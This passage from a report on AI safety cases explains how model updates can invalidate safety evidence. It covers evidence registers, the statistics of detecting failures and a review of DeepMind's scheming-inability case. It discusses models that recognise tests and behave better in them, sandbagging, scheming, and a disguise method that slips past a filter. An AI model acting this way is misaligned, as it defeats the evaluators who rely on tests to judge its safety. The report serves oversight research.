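| New knowledge of attacks | Filter, perhaps ability | The testers did not know about the new method |

For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds more changes to the list, including replacement sensors, different payloads and changes to a cloud service. It recommends analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, but a change to what the robot can physically do may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

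### Tracing two changes

Suppose the company adds internet search to the assistant. The tools claim is now false. The ability claim is still true, because it covers only the model without tools, but it now gives the conclusion little support, so the biologists would have to repeat their tests with search switched on. The filter claim is in doubt, because the testers never tried answers that the assistant had copied from web pages. The users claim is unaffected unless someone discovers that a web page can hide a dangerous answer from the filter.

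For the second change, suppose the company alters nothing, but a researcher publishes a way of disguising requests that gets past the filter 30 per cent of the time. The filter claim is now false. The trick also undermines the users claim, even though the same laboratories have access and the same staff are on duty, because the staff read only the conversations that the filter flags. It has therefore defeated two safeguards that looked separate. The safety case now depends more on the ability claim, so the company should check whether the trick also makes the model more capable.

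### Can software find the broken claims?

Buhl and colleagues see this kind of tracing as one reason to write a safety case, because an explicit argument makes it easier to see how the failure of one safeguard affects the whole system. But engineers who make several changes a week may forget to do this tracing.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, using software to help keep the cases up to date. Researchers had already suggested something similar for autonomous systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two important parts of the proposal. "Checkable safety arguments" connect claims to the state of the system in a form a computer can check. "Safety performance indicators" are live measurements tied to particular claims.

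The laboratory company could connect its claim about the assistant's tools to the assistant's settings file. If an engineer switched on internet search, the software would mark the claim as false, follow the links up to the conclusion and warn the safety team that the conclusion had lost some of its support. The company could also run 1,000 known dangerous answers through the filter every night and raise an alarm if the filter missed more than 1 per cent.

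The settings check would probably work well, but the nightly test has two weaknesses. If the filter's true miss rate were 0.8 per cent, which is within the claim, chance alone would set off the alarm on nearly one night in five, and staff might soon learn to ignore it. The test would also miss the researcher's new trick, because the 1,000 answers include only known attacks.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a more detailed way to decide which evidence a change affects. For each piece of evidence, the developer lists the components it depends on, such as the model, tools and permissions, and how critical each one is. A default table then gives the consequence of a change.

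| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Under "retest", the developer may rely on the old evidence for its existing permission until a stated deadline, but not for any new decision. If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim counts as unresolved, and whoever authorised the system must consider whether it may keep running.

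This is better than treating every change alike, because developers can focus on the evidence most likely to be out of date. But somebody has to judge whether a change is a patch, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on an AI model. Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning or different prompting can change a model's behaviour qualitatively. The register also depends on people listing the right components. If the laboratory company forgot that its staff rely on the filter to choose which conversations they read, the register would show that a change to the filter had no effect on the users claim.

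Srivastava acknowledges that the table does not account for many small patches adding up, and suggests that organisations set their own cumulative limit. He is an independent researcher, his worked example is an invented customer-service agent, and nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

### Comparing each version with the last

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable argument for updates, which they call the "continuous-evolution pattern". Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this by showing that:

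- it followed a formal procedure for controlling the change
- safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version, or from another system chosen for comparison
- the live indicators are within limits that it set beforehand

The developer also keeps records of who checked and approved the revised case.

The second point is weaker than it sounds because a small test will rarely find a significant decline, so a developer that wanted to pass could run fewer tests. If an update doubled a failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, a developer that tested each version 1,000 times would miss the change more often than not.

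The continuous-evolution pattern would be stronger with a requirement that Lee and colleagues use in another pattern, for comparing an AI system with the people or software it replaces. In that pattern, the developer must show with a stated level of confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a set margin. A small test would usually fail to show this, so the developer would have a reason to run a larger one.

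Their only case study uses that other pattern. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 artificial tenders, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8 per cent with the AI system and 3.0 per cent with two people. This small difference is weak evidence of an improvement, and two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The study compared the AI system with people at one point in time and did not follow a model through an update, so the continuous-evolution pattern is still only an outline.

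There is also little evidence that fully dynamic safety cases would be practical for frontier models. Lee and colleagues list several obstacles, including too much live data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and a lack of common standards and tools. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a template for a cyber safety case.

### Could a "minimal increase" threshold work?

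American nuclear guidance treats a 10 per cent rise in the frequency of an accident as minimal. A similar rule for AI might let a developer release an update without approval if failures became no more than 10 per cent more common. The main difficulty would be measuring such a small rise.

Suppose a model's failure rate goes from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the developer needs about

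(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.011 × 0.989) / (0.011 − 0.010)² ≈ 163,000

independent trials of each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent (for a two-sided test) and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

A developer could probably do this if software marked the answers. But if an expert needed ten minutes for each answer, marking the trials of one version would take about 27,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work. Rarer failures take even more trials to measure. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000 would take about 16.5 million trials of each version.

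The trials also have to be independent. If a developer rewords each of 100 dangerous requests 1,630 times, the resulting 163,000 trials provide much less information than 163,000 independent ones would, because a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse many of the others.

Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose both versions fail on 0.9 per cent of requests, only the old one fails on another 0.1 per cent, and only the new one fails on a further 0.2 per cent. The developer then needs about 23,500 requests. This saving depends on the two versions failing on mostly the same requests, which may not be true after substantial retraining.

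Another option is to set a fixed ceiling on the failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, the developer needs only about 1,300 trials for a good chance of showing that it is below 2 per cent. Even a fixed ceiling needs more testing than people might expect. In Srivastava's example, an agent that breaks none of its rules in 60 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 6 per cent.

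A ceiling also stops small changes from adding up, as they can at a reactor. If each monthly update makes failures 10 per cent more common, a test of ordinary size is unlikely to detect any single increase, but after 12 updates a failure rate of 1.0 per cent will have risen to 3.1 per cent. Testing the original and the twelfth update about 700 times each would probably reveal the rise. Developers should therefore keep the original model and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous one.

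For deliberate misuse, the time skilled testers take to get past a model's safeguards would be a more useful measure than its failure rate, even if that rate is accurate. An attacker who finds one wording that works can keep using it, so a model that fails on 1 per cent of test requests may fail on all of that attacker's requests.

A minimal-increase threshold could therefore work for frequent failures that software can detect, such as refunds paid to the wrong customer. It would not work for rare catastrophes, because the developer could not run enough realistic trials to know whether the increase was minimal.

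### What if the tests are misleading?

More trials help only if the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use. Some models may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking request, and behave differently. Training may have rewarded good behaviour on requests that look like tests, so the difference need not involve a plan to deceive.

In an invented example, an old model fails 1 per cent of the time in tests and in use. An updated version recognises 80 per cent of tests and never fails those, but fails 3 per cent of the time otherwise. Its failure rate in tests is

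0.2 × 3 per cent = 0.6 per cent.

The update appears safer than the old version in tests, even though it fails three times as often in use. More trials would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Comparing test results with samples of real conversations could expose the difference, although rare failures would be hard to find in the samples too.

Second, testers may fail to discover what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who allow it five attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. A user who makes 200 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 98 per cent chance of success.

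Comparing a new version of a model with the old one can miss a large change in ability, because the developer may underestimate both versions by different amounts. With plain prompts, the old version might solve 20 per cent of a set of difficult tasks and the new one 22 per cent. With better tools and more attempts, the figures might be 25 and 60. When somebody finds a better way to get results from models, the developer should therefore repeat the ability tests on models already in use, as well as on the next release.

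### What did reviewers find in a real safety case?

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the safety case's clear structure and unusual openness, but found gaps that would make it hard to judge a later change.

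The most basic gap was that the case did not define the system it covered. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included long-term memory, tools and the software around it. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether adding a tool takes the system outside the case.

The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. This matters because the case relies on the model lacking stealth and situational awareness, and the company is likely to keep improving some of the abilities behind these because they make the product more useful. Google DeepMind assumes in its documents for the model that if it stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding danger level. That may be reasonable if progress is steady and tests are frequent, but a sudden improvement between tests could make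 the assumption false.

Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks it was given, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The case also did not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Their review included an example of new knowledge undermining a safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. This made an important premise of the case look weaker, even though Gemini had not changed.

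The reviewers judged the safety case by the stricter standard for a release, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on one or had written it only as research. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. A developer that updates its model every month could not wait that long for each version, so outside reviewers would have to focus on what had changed. To do that, they would need the case to record which evidence depended on which part of the system.

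### Do developers start testing too late?

Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York criticise most frontier safety cases for relying too much on tests at the end of development and treating a model as safe because nobody found a serious problem at release. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. The researchers warn that a safety case without a record of such decisions can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

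If all the evidence in a safety case comes from testing the finished model, retraining puts nearly all of it in doubt. A record of why engineers chose the training data and safeguards would at least help them see which earlier decisions an update had reversed.

But development records are less useful for an AI model than for an aircraft engine. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't infer its behaviour from their design decisions. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods of safety engineering may not transfer to AI, and their safety argument is an illustration that they have not tried on a real system.

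Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They observe that work on frontier safety cases considers what a model can do without reference to any particular setting. A developer with such a case might not notice that a customer had put the model in charge of a chemical plant. Habli is also an author of the Feakins paper, so the two papers are not independent.

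Habli and colleagues propose connecting the argument about the model to arguments about the wider system and the people it affects. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis, and its training penalises it for suggesting a risky drug unnecessarily. The safety case links that penalty to a claim about patients. If engineers later reduced the penalty, they could follow the link to the claim they had weakened. This seems most practical for a system with a known use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every customer's system, so customers would have to write part of the argument, and the developer would have to tell them about updates.

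### When the argument itself has to change

Some changes require the developer to make a different argument, not just provide new test results. Suppose the laboratory company retrains its model and the biologists find that it can now guide a beginner through the dangerous work. The company can no longer argue that the model is unable to help, so it wants to argue instead that the safeguards will stop anyone from getting that help. Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern, because Anthropic released it with stronger protections than its earlier models had.

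The company could delete the ability claim and leave the other three, which would make this look like a small edit. But the filter used to be a backup that caught answers that would not have been much use anyway, and now a single miss could be serious. The 2,000 test requests may be too few for the filter's new role, even if they were enough before.

The new argument also needs claims that the old one did not. In Lee and colleagues' example, a developer that relies on controls has to show that nobody will modify the model to get round them and that nobody will steal its weights. Theft mattered less for this hazard while the model was incapable, but a thief would now have a capable model without the filter, so the company's computer security has become part of the safety case. Arguments that rest on containing a model the developer does not trust also need evidence that the containment works.

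The opposite change is to rely less on filtering answers and more on removing dangerous knowledge during training, for example by leaving certain scientific papers out of the data. If the accident is the model writing dangerous instructions, removing the knowledge is prevention and filtering is mitigation, because the filter acts only after the model has written them. Relying more on removal therefore resembles a move from mitigation to prevention, while changing the argument from "the model cannot do this" to "safeguards stop it" resembles the reverse.

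Feakins and colleagues mention changing the training data as one way to limit a model's ability to help with weapons, but they think there is too much data for developers to remove the danger completely. They would add further safeguards for the remaining risk.

An invented example shows why dropping the filter would be risky. Suppose the original model gives useful answers to half of all dangerous requests and the filter misses 1 per cent of those answers, so users receive useful answers to 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests. After the company removes the knowledge, the model gives useful answers to only 2 per cent of such requests, a 25-fold reduction. Without the filter, however, all of those answers reach users, four times as many as before. With both measures, the figure would be 0.02 per cent, provided the filter still misses only 1 per cent.

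The company would need new evidence even if it kept the filter. A model trained on different data has new weights, so the old tests of the model's abilities and of the filter no longer apply. Biologists would have to check whether the model could work out the missing knowledge from related facts, or pick it up from documents that users upload. If customers can fine-tune the model, testers should also try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. As at a nuclear plant, the company can keep the filter at least until it has this evidence.
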